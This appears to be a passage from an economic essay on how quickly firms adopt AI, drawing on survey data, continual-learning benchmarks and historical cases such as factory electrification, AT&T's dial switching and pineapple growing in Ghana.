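Few of the firms without AI seem to have decided to adopt it and then been delayed. The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. According to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, just over 20 percent expected to in late 2025, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. If friction were mainly delaying firms that had already decided to adopt AI, the share planning to use it should have been well above the share using it, as it was in 2023. Most firms without AI had no such plan, either because they saw little benefit or because they had not looked into it.

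### From access to use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having access to AI from using it, and using it occasionally from using it for much of one's work. Their April 2025 essay cited an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, though that use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Those figures are out of date, but the distinction still matters when comparing AI with earlier technologies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that people have adopted AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million weekly users. Opening a web page takes less commitment than buying a computer, so comparing numbers of users overstates AI's adoption relative to the computer's.

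Newer measures of how deeply AI is used show growth from a low base. Allen's figures imply that fewer than a third of those who use generative AI at work use it daily. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 percent of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Scientists have taken up AI faster. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows that the AI-assisted share of working hours in scientific occupations rose from 3.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10.1 percent a year later. It had been 12.7 percent the quarter before, so single readings for one occupation are noisy.

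The most detailed record of use inside organisations comes from OpenAI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers the period from January 2024 to March 2026 and follows organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chatbot that employers administer for their staff. It measures the chatbot's output in tokens, the fragments of words in which AI companies count text. Output rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that already had the product in June 2025. These earlier customers therefore accounted for about half of the total increase.

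Half of the growth came after the purchase, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction. The cause is less clear, because employees had nine months to learn, but the models also improved in that time, and newer models may write longer answers to the same question.

The same study covered 1,764 organisations six months after each adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. Early-career staff sent many more messages than senior staff, and marketing staff sent more than executives. Among listed American companies, those that bought the product were larger than those that did not, and spent more on research and development. OpenAI employed or paid all five researchers. Their records leave out personal accounts and rival products, so a company without ChatGPT Enterprise may still use AI heavily.

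### Effects on productivity and jobs

Workers report that AI saves them some time. Bick, Blandin and Deming survey a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), the reported savings rose from 1.6 percent of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.2 percent in early 2026. In late 2025, the savings were 2.0 percent and 41 percent of workers used generative AI, so each user saved an average of about two hours in a 40-hour week.

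Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. This doesn't rule out a gain of 2 percent, which is hard to notice in a firm's accounts. Workers may also overestimate the time they save or take it as slack, and productivity can dip for a while after a firm adopts a new technology. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. Even that would be a modest effect for a technology that 69 percent of their firms already used.

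Few firms report effects on jobs either. In the Census survey that Tabarrok describes, 2.3 percent of firms said in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Those shares had barely changed in two years, while measured AI use had more than tripled. Part of that increase came from the change in wording. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66 percent of firms using AI use it only to help people with tasks they already had. But firms that use AI in more functions and invest more in adapting their operations are more likely to report job cuts, so the average may be a poor guide to what happens when a firm adopts AI more extensively.

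### Who uses AI when the product is the same

People who do similar work and have access to similar AI products use them to different degrees, so AI's ability does not fully explain how much people use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked workers' use of AI to detailed job tasks. In 80 percent of occupations, at least one in five workers used AI, but in most of them fewer than half did, and some people used it for many more tasks than others in similar jobs. Measures of how well AI suits a worker's tasks explain only about half of the variation in use among workers.

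The other half need not all be friction, because two accountants with the same job description can have different clients and different standards. The reasons non-users give suggest a mixture. Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults who do not use chatbots why they don't. Not knowing how to use them was a major or minor reason for 55 percent, which is clearly friction. Distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a reason for 76 percent, which is a complaint about quality, though it may be out of date. Lack of interest, at 83 percent, could be either. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which nearly half of those who don't use AI at work had ethical objections, which a more capable model would not resolve, or worried about privacy and security.

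### Software and the slower sectors

Software development is the nearest thing to adoption without outside obstacles. Programmers need no licence, their product travels over the internet, and an automated test can often show within minutes whether it works. The AI companies themselves face the fewest obstacles, since they don't have to buy the tool from anybody. Patel collects several measurements from them:

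- METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.
- The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used its coding agents most went from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August.
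- Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

These changes took months, and they followed a period in which programmers had the tools but gained little from them. Patel reminded Amodei of a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20 percent less productive. Amodei replied that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15 to 20 percent overall in early 2026, up from 5 percent six months earlier, when the effect was too small to notice. This fits well with Gross's account of the tractor, which farmers adopted quickly for one kind of work once it could do that work.

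Other sectors are far behind. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts AI use in May 2026 at 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail, compared with 19.8 percent nationally. In the Ramp index, hotels and restaurants rank last and construction second to last.

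The amount of reading, writing and analysis in an industry's work is a better guide to this order than legal barriers are. Finance is among the most heavily regulated industries and comes second, while a shop needs nobody's permission to use a chatbot. Health care, also heavily regulated, reached 27.6 percent in early October, slightly above the national figure in Kent Applied's chart, though the Ramp index places it below retail. Allen notes that finance and professional services, the heaviest users among the large industries in the comparison, also have the highest output per employee of the service industries. The tractor likewise paid first where it replaced expensive labour. But these figures do not distinguish a hospital that drafts letters with AI from one that lets AI choose treatments, and regulation applies mainly to the second.

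The rapid spread of AI in software also cannot be attributed to low barriers alone. Models are best at programming because developers can train them on problems with checkable answers. As Patel pointed out to Amodei, a company's code also records much of what a new employee would otherwise spend months learning. Few other workplaces keep such a record. AI therefore works better in software and faces less friction there than in retail or construction, so comparing these sectors cannot separate the two effects.

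### From these figures to advanced AI

Nearly all of this evidence is about tools that people direct. Firms and workers with access to the same product adopt it at different speeds, which shows that friction is real, but AI still spread quickly through programming once the models were good enough. This evidence does not establish how long advanced AI would take to spread, because greater ability changes how much friction there is as well as how valuable the product is.

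As AI improves, the monetary costs of adopting it matter less to firms, but waiting times shrink only if someone acts to shorten them. The firm at the start of this section turned down a saving of $100 a month because of $90 in set-up and training. If AI could do an entire job worth $5,000 a month, the same $90 would make no difference, and an AI that set itself up would remove most of it. A six-month approval process would still take six months unless somebody shortened it, though the firm would have a strong reason to try, because each month of waiting would cost it nearly $5,000 per job.

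The projection that 90 percent of firms will adopt AI by 2033 is therefore a poor forecast for advanced AI, which could spread faster or slower. Firms that already pay for a chatbot could switch to a much stronger system within days, as they do with each new model. Letting that system run a department would be a new decision, and the nine-year curve does not show how long firms would take to make it.

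Better evidence would come from comparing how much organisations that already have accounts use AI before and after they get a much stronger model. Their use should jump within weeks if the model's ability had been the constraint, but rise slowly over years if habits and procedures had been. Records like OpenAI's could show this if researchers compared them with the dates of model releases.

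## Learning to use a new technology

Learning is the cause of social lag that advanced AI seems most likely to remove. People delay adopting a technology while they find out whether it is profitable and how to use it well. Firms may also keep older equipment because their workers already know how to run it.

### Pineapple growers in Ghana

In the 1990s, farmers in southern Ghana began switching from growing maize and cassava for nearby cities to growing pineapple for export to Europe. Conley and Udry (2008) studied three villages in *Learning About a New Technology*, where the share of farmers growing pineapple rose from under 10 percent in 1990 to over 46 percent in 1997. Pineapple needed fertilizer, and the farmers disagreed about how much. The agriculture ministry recommended 400 kilograms per hectare, more than ten times what they used on average.

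Finding the best amount of fertilizer by trial was slow. Farmers finished fertilizing about six months after planting and harvested about 30 weeks after that. The fruit on a plot had to ripen together for export, so the farmer had to treat every plant alike and could test only one amount per crop. Other farmers' harvests were therefore useful evidence.

Neighbours may behave alike without learning from each other, because they have the same soil and rain. To distinguish learning from shared conditions, Conley and Udry followed 180 households from 1996 to 1998 and interviewed them about every six weeks. They asked each farmer about seven randomly chosen others in the village and counted two farmers as contacts if either had gone to the other for advice. They then looked for surprises, meaning harvests that made more or less money than those on similar plots nearby. If farmers learn from their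 contacts, a contact's surprise should affect how much fertilizer they use next, even after allowing for what farmers on adjacent land are doing.

The results fitted this prediction:

- Farmers abandoned amounts that had disappointed their contacts. A one-standard-deviation increase in such bad news raised the probability of starting or stopping fertilizer use by 59 percentage points, from a typical 13 percent.
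- Farmers moved towards amounts that had done surprisingly well. A one-standard-deviation increase in good news about larger amounts raised spending on fertilizer by about 4 cedis per plant, when the average was 2.
- Only farmers who had taken up pineapple in 1994 or later responded to good news, and the news that influenced farmers came from experienced growers.
- The same method found no learning about maize and cassava, which everyone already knew how to grow.

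These estimates are based on 107 changes in fertilizer use by 47 farmers. All the farmers already grew pineapple, so the study shows how people learn to use a technology well, but not that ignorance kept others from adopting it. Lack of money may have been the larger obstacle, since pineapple growers had nearly six times as much non-land wealth as other farmers.

*Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) provides more direct evidence on adoption. It found that among rural Indian households, not knowing how to manage high-yielding seeds was a significant barrier, which shrank as farmers and their neighbours gained experience. But Conley and Udry cite an experiment in western Kenya in which information had little influence on decisions about fertilizer. The share of delay that comes from learning evidently differs between places and technologies.

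### Skills that fit the old equipment

A worker who has mastered one machine may be worse off switching to a better one. Chari and Hopenhayn (1991) modeled this problem in *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology*. In their model, each technology requires skills specific to its vintage, the period in which it appeared.

A simple example shows why this slows diffusion. Suppose a novice on the old machine produces 100 units in the first half of a career, experience raises output by 40 percent in the second half, and a new machine produces 20 percent more at every skill level.

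| Worker | Stays with or joins the old machine | Moves to or joins the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through a career, experienced on the old machine | 140 | 120 |
| Starting a career | 100 + 140 = 240 | 120 + 168 = 288 |

The experienced worker stays with the old machine and the beginner chooses the new one, so the old machine disappears only as its operators retire. If the new machine were 50 percent better, the experienced worker would produce 150 by switching and would switch at once. Chari and Hopenhayn reach a similar result for the whole economy, with faster technical progress shifting workers towards more recent technologies and speeding up diffusion.

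Some beginners also join the old technology, because novices produce more when they work with experienced colleagues. *Vintage human capital and learning curves* (2014) shows how this can lead identical workers to choose technologies of different ages. A new technology has no experienced workers at first, which helps explain why its use peaks some time after it appears in Chari and Hopenhayn's model. The model shows that specialised skills can be enough to make a technology spread slowly, but it doesn't measure how much of any real delay they caused.

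Only the first advanced AI system to learn a new machine would go through a novice stage. Every copy of that trained system would produce 168 from its first day, and firms would not have to wait for a generation of operators to retire.

AI could also prolong the life of old equipment. Some firms replace a system only when the last people who understand it leave, and an AI that had learned the system would remove that reason to replace it. Experienced workers could keep old machines competitive for a while by accepting lower pay. AI would make changing technology cheaper, but firms would still change only if the new machine was worth its price.

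### Training once and pooling experience

Human skills are expensive partly because each person has to learn them from scratch. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), points out that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, and that employees in many jobs take years to earn back their cost.

An AI developer pays to teach a model a skill only once. If teaching a model to use a new accounting system cost $10 million and 100,000 firms used the result, the cost would be $100 per firm, and all of them would get the skill at the same time. Patel describes how AI companies already buy practice environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel, and every customer then receives the skill with the next release.

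Copies can also pool what they learn after release, which could save years in a case like pineapple growing. Suppose that profits on similar plots vary with a standard deviation of 40 percent, for reasons unrelated to fertilizer. The average of n harvests then has a standard error of 40/√n percent, so it takes 100 harvests to estimate the profit from one amount of fertilizer with a standard error of 4 percent. A farmer who learns the results of three plots a year, including the farmer's own, would need about 33 years. AI systems managing 100 farms and sharing their results would have an equally precise estimate after one crop.

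The same formula shows why pooling brings diminishing returns. Reducing the error from 4 percent to 0.4 percent would take 10,000 harvests. Patel expects something similar in office work. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would learn a great deal from their clients, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth copy may learn little that the others haven't.

Sharing experience already works on a small scale. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), AI agents dealt with simulated bank customers in 97 tasks, attempting each task four times. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents, but some also wrote down lessons after each conversation and could look them up later. For the model Mistral Large, lessons based only on whether an attempt had succeeded raised the success rate to 1.6 times the rate without memory. Lessons based on the correct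 steps, which the agent saw after a failure, raised it to 2.6 times the rate without memory.

The researchers then gave each of two models the lessons that the other had written. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points from Claude Sonnet 5's lessons, while Claude gained about 7 from Mistral's. Firms that change supplier may therefore be able to keep what their AI workers have learned. But the agents repeated the same tasks and received perfectly accurate feedback, which makes learning easier than in most jobs. All three researchers work for the company that develops the memory system.

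Companies would resist pooling their experience. A company that has learned how to reduce waste in its factory will not want its AI supplier to pass the method on to competitors. Experience would then accumulate separately inside each company, and smaller companies would learn more slowly because they have fewer copies of the AI at work.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down. Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) uses the example of learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines instead a series of students who each make one attempt and leave at the first mistake, so that the next student has only written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, but users can give a language model that forgets each session little more than such notes.

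Mowshowitz replies that an AI's notes can run to hundreds of thousands of words, that it can write programs to handle the parts it finds difficult, and that the user can have the identical AI try again as often as necessary. He thinks that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly. This would be a good answer for a skill that millions of customers want, but it is less convincing for one that matters only to a single office, because nobody would pay for the work.

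Tacit knowledge makes a skill harder to acquire, but not harder to copy between AI systems. A master craftsman who cannot explain a technique has to train apprentices for years. A model stores its skills in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so copying the weights also copies skills that nobody has put into words. Second Thoughts mentions Patel's suggestion that Google could one day make a million copies of an AI equal to its best engineers, with their judgement and tacit knowledge intact.

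Local knowledge is harder to spread because it is useful in only one place. In Patel's example of the biologist's slides, a copy trained at another laboratory would know what macrophages look like, but not how they look on slides prepared differently. Second Thoughts describes a similar problem with a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, which did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in actual hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

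An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need about as long as a new colleague to pick up a laboratory's local knowledge. If a biologist corrected 30 of its judgements a day and it needed 300 corrections, it would be ready in ten working days. Every other copy in the laboratory would then have the skill, and the laboratory would keep it when someone resigned. Firms already accept delays of this length when they hire, so the need for local knowledge would not by itself explain decades of slow adoption.

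An AI that needed a hundred times as many examples as a person could make up for this when learning skills used in many places, because a hundred copies could gather examples at once. It would face a longer delay in the laboratory, which produces a limited number of slides. At 30 corrections a day, collecting 30,000 would take 1,000 working days, or about four years.

### Learning on the job in late 2026

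Continual learning means improving through experience while keeping earlier skills. A standard language model stops changing when its training ends. Developers have two main ways around this:

- They can leave the weights alone and give the model a memory, such as notes or transcripts of earlier work. People can read and correct these notes, but a short summary may leave out what mattered. Patel found that Claude Code often reversed an improvement because its summary of the session had not recorded the reason for it.
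- They can update the weights. The system in *CLaaS* (2026) does this with experience from an agent's actual use and then loads the changed model straight back into service. The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older skills.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) concludes that further training can improve how agents use their stored experience, and recommends developing the two methods together. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

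It is difficult to measure how well AI learns on the job, because a strong model may do well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice on the same series of tasks, once with its past experience and once starting afresh each time. They measured learning as:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

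In one series, the agent answered 40 questions about a database with obscure labels and scored higher when it needed fewer searches. The labels and formats changed halfway through, so the agent also had to discard what no longer applied.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained 25.4 percent across six fields. With a gain of that size, a system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience would reach about 55. Claude Sonnet 4.6 simply kept the full record of its earlier work, which worked better than most of the dedicated memory systems. Systems quickly got better at predicting sales but learned almost nothing from a series of studies on disease. They often held on to early mistakes even after feedback revealed them.

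The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) uses tasks closer to office work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the levels and completed 23.3 percent of the tasks. Detailed feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems.

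The exam's scores reflect both learning and general ability. An agent that fails the second level may have forgotten what it learned in the first, or it may find the work too hard, and in both cases it cannot attempt the remaining three levels. All the systems had fixed weights, so the exam tested memory rather than retraining. Together, the two tests show that AI systems in 2026 could learn from experience, but not reliably enough for an employer to expect them to improve as steadily as a good recruit.

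Forecasts of when this will change are closer together than the arguments about it suggest. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office jobs as easily as people do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that current models differ from people only in degree, in that they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. He added that AI might still reach a very high standard by learning from far more data than any person sees.

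These forecasts are about when advanced AI will arrive, because such AI would have to be able to learn an unfamiliar job. Until it arrives, AI will spread faster through jobs that resemble its training than through jobs that depend on months of local experience.

### Results that take time

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that some learning requires contact with the world, however clever the learner. Reed is responding to the idea that AI systems in an isolated data centre could improve themselves until they excelled at everything, and starts from the claim that nobody becomes good at most things without practice. AI companies have plenty of code for their systems to practise on, but for most other work they have only descriptions and advice. Reading about negotiation is no substitute for negotiating, and a system that can learn more from each example still needs examples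 to learn from.

Reed thinks simulation would not fill the gap, for two reasons. First, an AI cannot tell whether it is improving at a task without a reliable measure of success. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Second, some information does not exist yet. Customers reveal what they will pay for a new product only when somebody offers it to them, so a simulator has nothing to copy.

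Reed's argument is strong against the idea that AI could learn to use a technology in an isolated data centre, but weaker as a case for slow adoption. AI companies can put their models to work in real firms, where much of the practice can happen at the same time. For example, a thousand shops could try a thousand prices in one week. A newly hired manager also starts without any practice at the firm, but does useful work while learning. Experience from industries where deployment is easy might also carry over to the rest, as a reader of the essay suggested.

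Reed doubts that AI researchers could design a superb learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. The need for such problems might delay advanced AI, but it would not slow the spread of a system that already learned well.

The part of Reed's argument that applies even to advanced AI concerns serial time, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. When each trial depends on the result of the last, the total time is roughly:

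number of successive trials × (time to get a result + time to decide what to try next)

AI can shorten the time people take to study each result and decide on the next trial, and pooling can reduce the number of successive trials by testing many options at once, but neither makes a result arrive sooner. Suppose a firm needs three successive trials of a sales email, which gets its replies in a day, and managers take four weeks to agree on each new version. The process takes 87 days with people deciding and about three with AI. A pineapple grower who also needs three trials waits 54 weeks for each crop. If people take ten weeks to study each harvest, the three trials take 192 weeks. They would still take 162 weeks if an AI studied each harvest in minutes.

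*Second Thoughts* contrasts two AI systems in the same way. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and surpassed every human at chess in three hours, in a game where the rules determine the result immediately. The work behind Waymo's self-driving cars has taken about twenty years because the developers had to test each stage on real roads.

A long wait for results does not have to delay every user in turn. In Ghana, farmers learned from a few contacts, who had learned from a few others, and pineapple spread to nearly half of the farmers in seven years, long enough for about seven crops. If AI systems ran the early trials and shared the results, the first users would still wait for their harvests, but everyone else could use those results from the start. Learning would then delay first use much as it does now, but add little to the time between first and wide use.

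## Reorganising existing firms

A firm can know how to use a new technology and still gain little from it, because the rest of the firm is set up for the old one. Advanced AI could do the planning and analysis needed to reorganise the firm, but changing buildings and contracts and making decisions may take as long as before.

### Why changing one task may not pay

Some technologies fit into a firm as it is. Farmers who planted hybrid corn hardly had to change how they farmed, and a bank can use AI to check payments for fraud without altering its other work. But a shop that wanted to use AI predictions to send goods before customers ordered them would have to redesign its warehouses, deliveries and returns.

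*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) models the harder case. A firm has several departments, each with its own task, and all of them depend on one shared task, such as handling orders. Automating a task saves money. The firm also saves money when a department's own task and the shared task use the same method, because nobody has to convert records between paper and digital.

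Suppose a department's part of the work costs $1 per unit. Automating either task saves 15 cents, and using the same method for both saves 20 cents. The table shows the result for five departments and omits the model's term for the complexity of large firms.

| What the firm automates | Cost per unit in each department | Cost per unit in the whole firm | Tasks to convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.80 | $4.00 | 0 |
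| The shared task only | $0.85 | $4.25 | 1 |
| Everything | $0.50 | $2.50 | 6 |

Automating only the shared task makes the firm worse off, so a manager who tried it as a pilot would conclude that the technology did not work. Automating everything saves $1.50 per unit but requires converting six tasks. If each conversion costs $100,000, the firm needs to sell 400,000 units to recover the money. If AI could plan and carry out each conversion for $10,000, 40,000 units would be enough, and many smaller firms would find the change worthwhile.

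The model explains how a well-run firm can turn down a technology that would eventually save it a lot. Only historical cases can show how often this happens and how many years it delays adoption.

### How factories adopted electricity

The best-known case is the electrification of American factories between 1880 and 1930, which the economic historian Paul David made famous by comparing it to the adoption of computers. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes the engineering in detail. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

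Manufacturers first used electricity to drive machinery in about 1883. They went on to use it in three ways:

| System | What drove the machines | What the factory could change |
|---|---|---|
| Electric line shaft, from the 1880s | A large motor in place of the steam engine | Very little inside the building |
| Group drive, from the 1890s | One motor for each group of machines | The position of departments, and which groups ran at a given time |
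| Unit drive, widespread from the 1920s | A motor for each machine | The order of the machines and the design of the building |

Replacing the steam engine with electric motors saved little money. Fuel or purchased power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so even group drive, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, reduced total costs by less than 1 percent. In large plants, steam was at first still the cheaper way to turn the shafts.

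The large gains came with unit drive. Once the shafts were gone, managers could place machines in the order that the work followed, and cranes could travel overhead. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. In 1901 a Columbia University professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same machines, floor space and workers. These manufacturers had chosen to electrify and were describing their own success, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

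National figures also show a large, delayed effect. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause shared across most of manufacturing.

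Ignorance cannot explain the whole delay. By 1904 most observers already expected nearly every large machine to have its own motor eventually. But electric motors supplied only a quarter of the power for driving machinery in 1909, and it took until 1929 for them to supply 78 percent. David and Wright give several reasons for the wait:

- Many factories built for steam or water power were still serviceable, so replacing them did not pay.
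- Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when utilities built large power stations and regional networks.
- Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended.
- Conditions for investment were good in the 1920s, so firms built many new plants.

A sensible owner might keep an outdated factory because it is already paid for. Suppose the old factory makes goods at a running cost of $90 each. A new electric factory would cut that to $75, but the building and equipment would add $20, for a total of $95. The owner would keep the old factory until repairs added more than $5 to the cost of each unit, while anyone who needed a new factory anyway would build the electric one.

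Advanced AI would do most of the redesign work in a case like the electrification of factories. Engineers took about two decades to go from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor to recommending a motor for every machine, whereas AI could have compared thousands of floor plans in a day. Part of that time went into improving the motors, which AI could have sped up less. AI would have had little effect on the next two decades, when owners were waiting for old plants to wear out and for power to become cheaper.

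Office work would probably reorganise faster than factories did during electrification. An insurance company would mostly have to replace software and procedures, and if AI could rewrite these cheaply, the company would have a reason to scrap the old ones early. Electrification is a better guide to factories, warehouses and hospitals, whose buildings would still be expensive to replace.

### The productivity J-curve

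Most spending on reorganisation does not appear in a firm's accounts as investment. When employees spend a year designing a new way to take orders, the firm sells less for the same wages, although it is building something valuable. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how this distorts total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. In simple form:

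measured growth ≈ true growth − (i × gI) + (k × gK)

Here i is unmeasured investment as a share of output, and gI is the growth rate of that investment. k is the share of income that comes from unmeasured capital, such as the finished ordering system, and gK is the growth rate of that capital. Statisticians miss some output while firms are building the new system, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later they miss an input, because the system helps produce goods but isn't counted as capital, so measured productivity growth is too high.

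The table works through two years with invented numbers.

| | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| True growth | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Unmeasured investment (share × growth) | 4% × 30% = 1.2% | 5% × 2% = 0.1% |
| Unmeasured capital (share × growth) | 1% × 20% = 0.2% | 8% × 10% = 0.8% |
| Measured growth | 1.0% | 2.7% |

True growth is the same in both years, but measured growth is half the true rate in the early year and about a third too high in the late one. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a rough J shape.

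To estimate the size of unmeasured investment, the three economists compared companies' stock-market values with the assets on their books. Each dollar of research and development capital was associated with about $1.90 to $3.00 of market value, depending on what else the calculation allowed for. They attribute the excess over one dollar to assets that accountants do not record and to the cost of adjusting to new equipment. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that, with unmeasured investment connected with computer hardware and software included, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed. The method assumes that share prices are right. If investors were too optimistic, or valued a company for its lack of competitors, the estimate would be too high.

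In the 2018 paper, the economists also asked whether AI could already explain the slowdown in American growth. For it to do so, firms would have had to make between $2.70 and $4.10 of unmeasured investment for every recorded dollar they spent on AI. The economists found this plausible for 2017, but thought AI spending in earlier years was too small to explain much of the slowdown.

A J-curve is hard to distinguish from failure during its initial dip. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey who saw no effect of AI on productivity may have been building systems that will raise it later, or they may have bought tools of little use. Their answers would be the same in either case until any benefits appeared.

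If AI did the redesign itself, the dip would be shorter. It would also be shallower if the AI cost less than the employees who now do this work. If it finished the new ordering system in a month, the firm would lose one month of its employees' output instead of twelve. But the firm also has to teach customers to order online, which is one of the economists' examples of unmeasured investment, and customers may not learn any faster just because the system is finished early.

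### Telephone switching at AT&T

AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry for most of the twentieth century, took decades to automate the narrow task of connecting calls, which its operators did by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, had converted 32 percent of its system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and finished in 1978.

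AT&T had capital and capable managers, and it made its equipment in its own factory. It also had a strong reason to automate. The number of possible connections among n subscribers is n(n − 1)/2, so a city with 45,000 subscribers had more than a billion. As cities grew, AT&T needed more operators per call and struggled to find them.

Feigenbaum and Gross used company records to trace what else had to change. Operators also timed calls, wrote out bills and helped callers who had the wrong number, so AT&T had to find other ways to do these jobs. It had to replace handsets, rewire exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. Regulators had to approve any change in prices, and customers had to learn to dial.

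Callers in large cities used to ask the operator for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and they could not enter the name on a dial with only numbers. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the numbers, so that callers could dial the first three letters of the name. A capable AI might have suggested this in minutes, but AT&T would still have had to manufacture and deliver the new telephones.

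The two economists used more than 26,000 newspaper pages and a company list to find when 688 cities first switched to dial, up to April 1940. They then used census records to compare telephone employment before and after the switch, mainly in smaller cities, which usually converted all at once. The number of operators fell by nearly half. AT&T's engineers had expected the machines to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent, but the company still needed people for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. It also employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers after the switch.

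The employment figures confirm that AT&T reorganised when it automated, but they do not show how long the reorganisation delayed adoption. Before 1919, the technology's limitations also caused delay. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s found that automatic equipment was no better or cheaper than operators, and it took another decade to become as fast and accurate. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the wait after 1919 to small exchanges, which had little complexity for a machine to reduce. On their account, many towns waited because the switch was not yet profitable for them. But a few independent companies installed Strowger's switch early in small rural exchanges, where it was difficult to have an operator on duty all night.

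Advanced AI would make interdependent systems less of an obstacle, especially in firms that run on software. It could find every program that depends on the one being replaced, rewrite them together and test the change on a copy of the system first. The obstacle would remain where the firm does not control the connected parts, such as the telephones in customers' homes and the regulators' price rules in AT&T's case.

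Interdependence may also explain why AI has often changed jobs less than people expected. Narayanan recalls that in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, although Narayanan knows of no specific ability in which radiologists are better than AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Interdependence would be much less of a problem for an AI that could do everything a radiologist does, including talking to surgeons and deciding which scan to read first, than for a program that only reads scans.

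### Football makers in Pakistan

A technology that needs almost no reorganisation can still fail if it harms the people who have to use it. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, found this in Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose firms make about 30 million footballs a year. Workers there used metal dies to cut pentagons and hexagons from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers designed a die that cut more pentagons from each sheet. By their conservative estimate, it lowered total costs by about 1 percent, in an industry with average profit margins of 8 percent.

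In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. Another 18 firms received $300 in cash, the value of the die, and 79 received nothing. The researchers expected the first group to adopt the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the others. After 15 months, only five of the 35 firms had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One firm that had received nothing had also adopted it and bought 40 dies.

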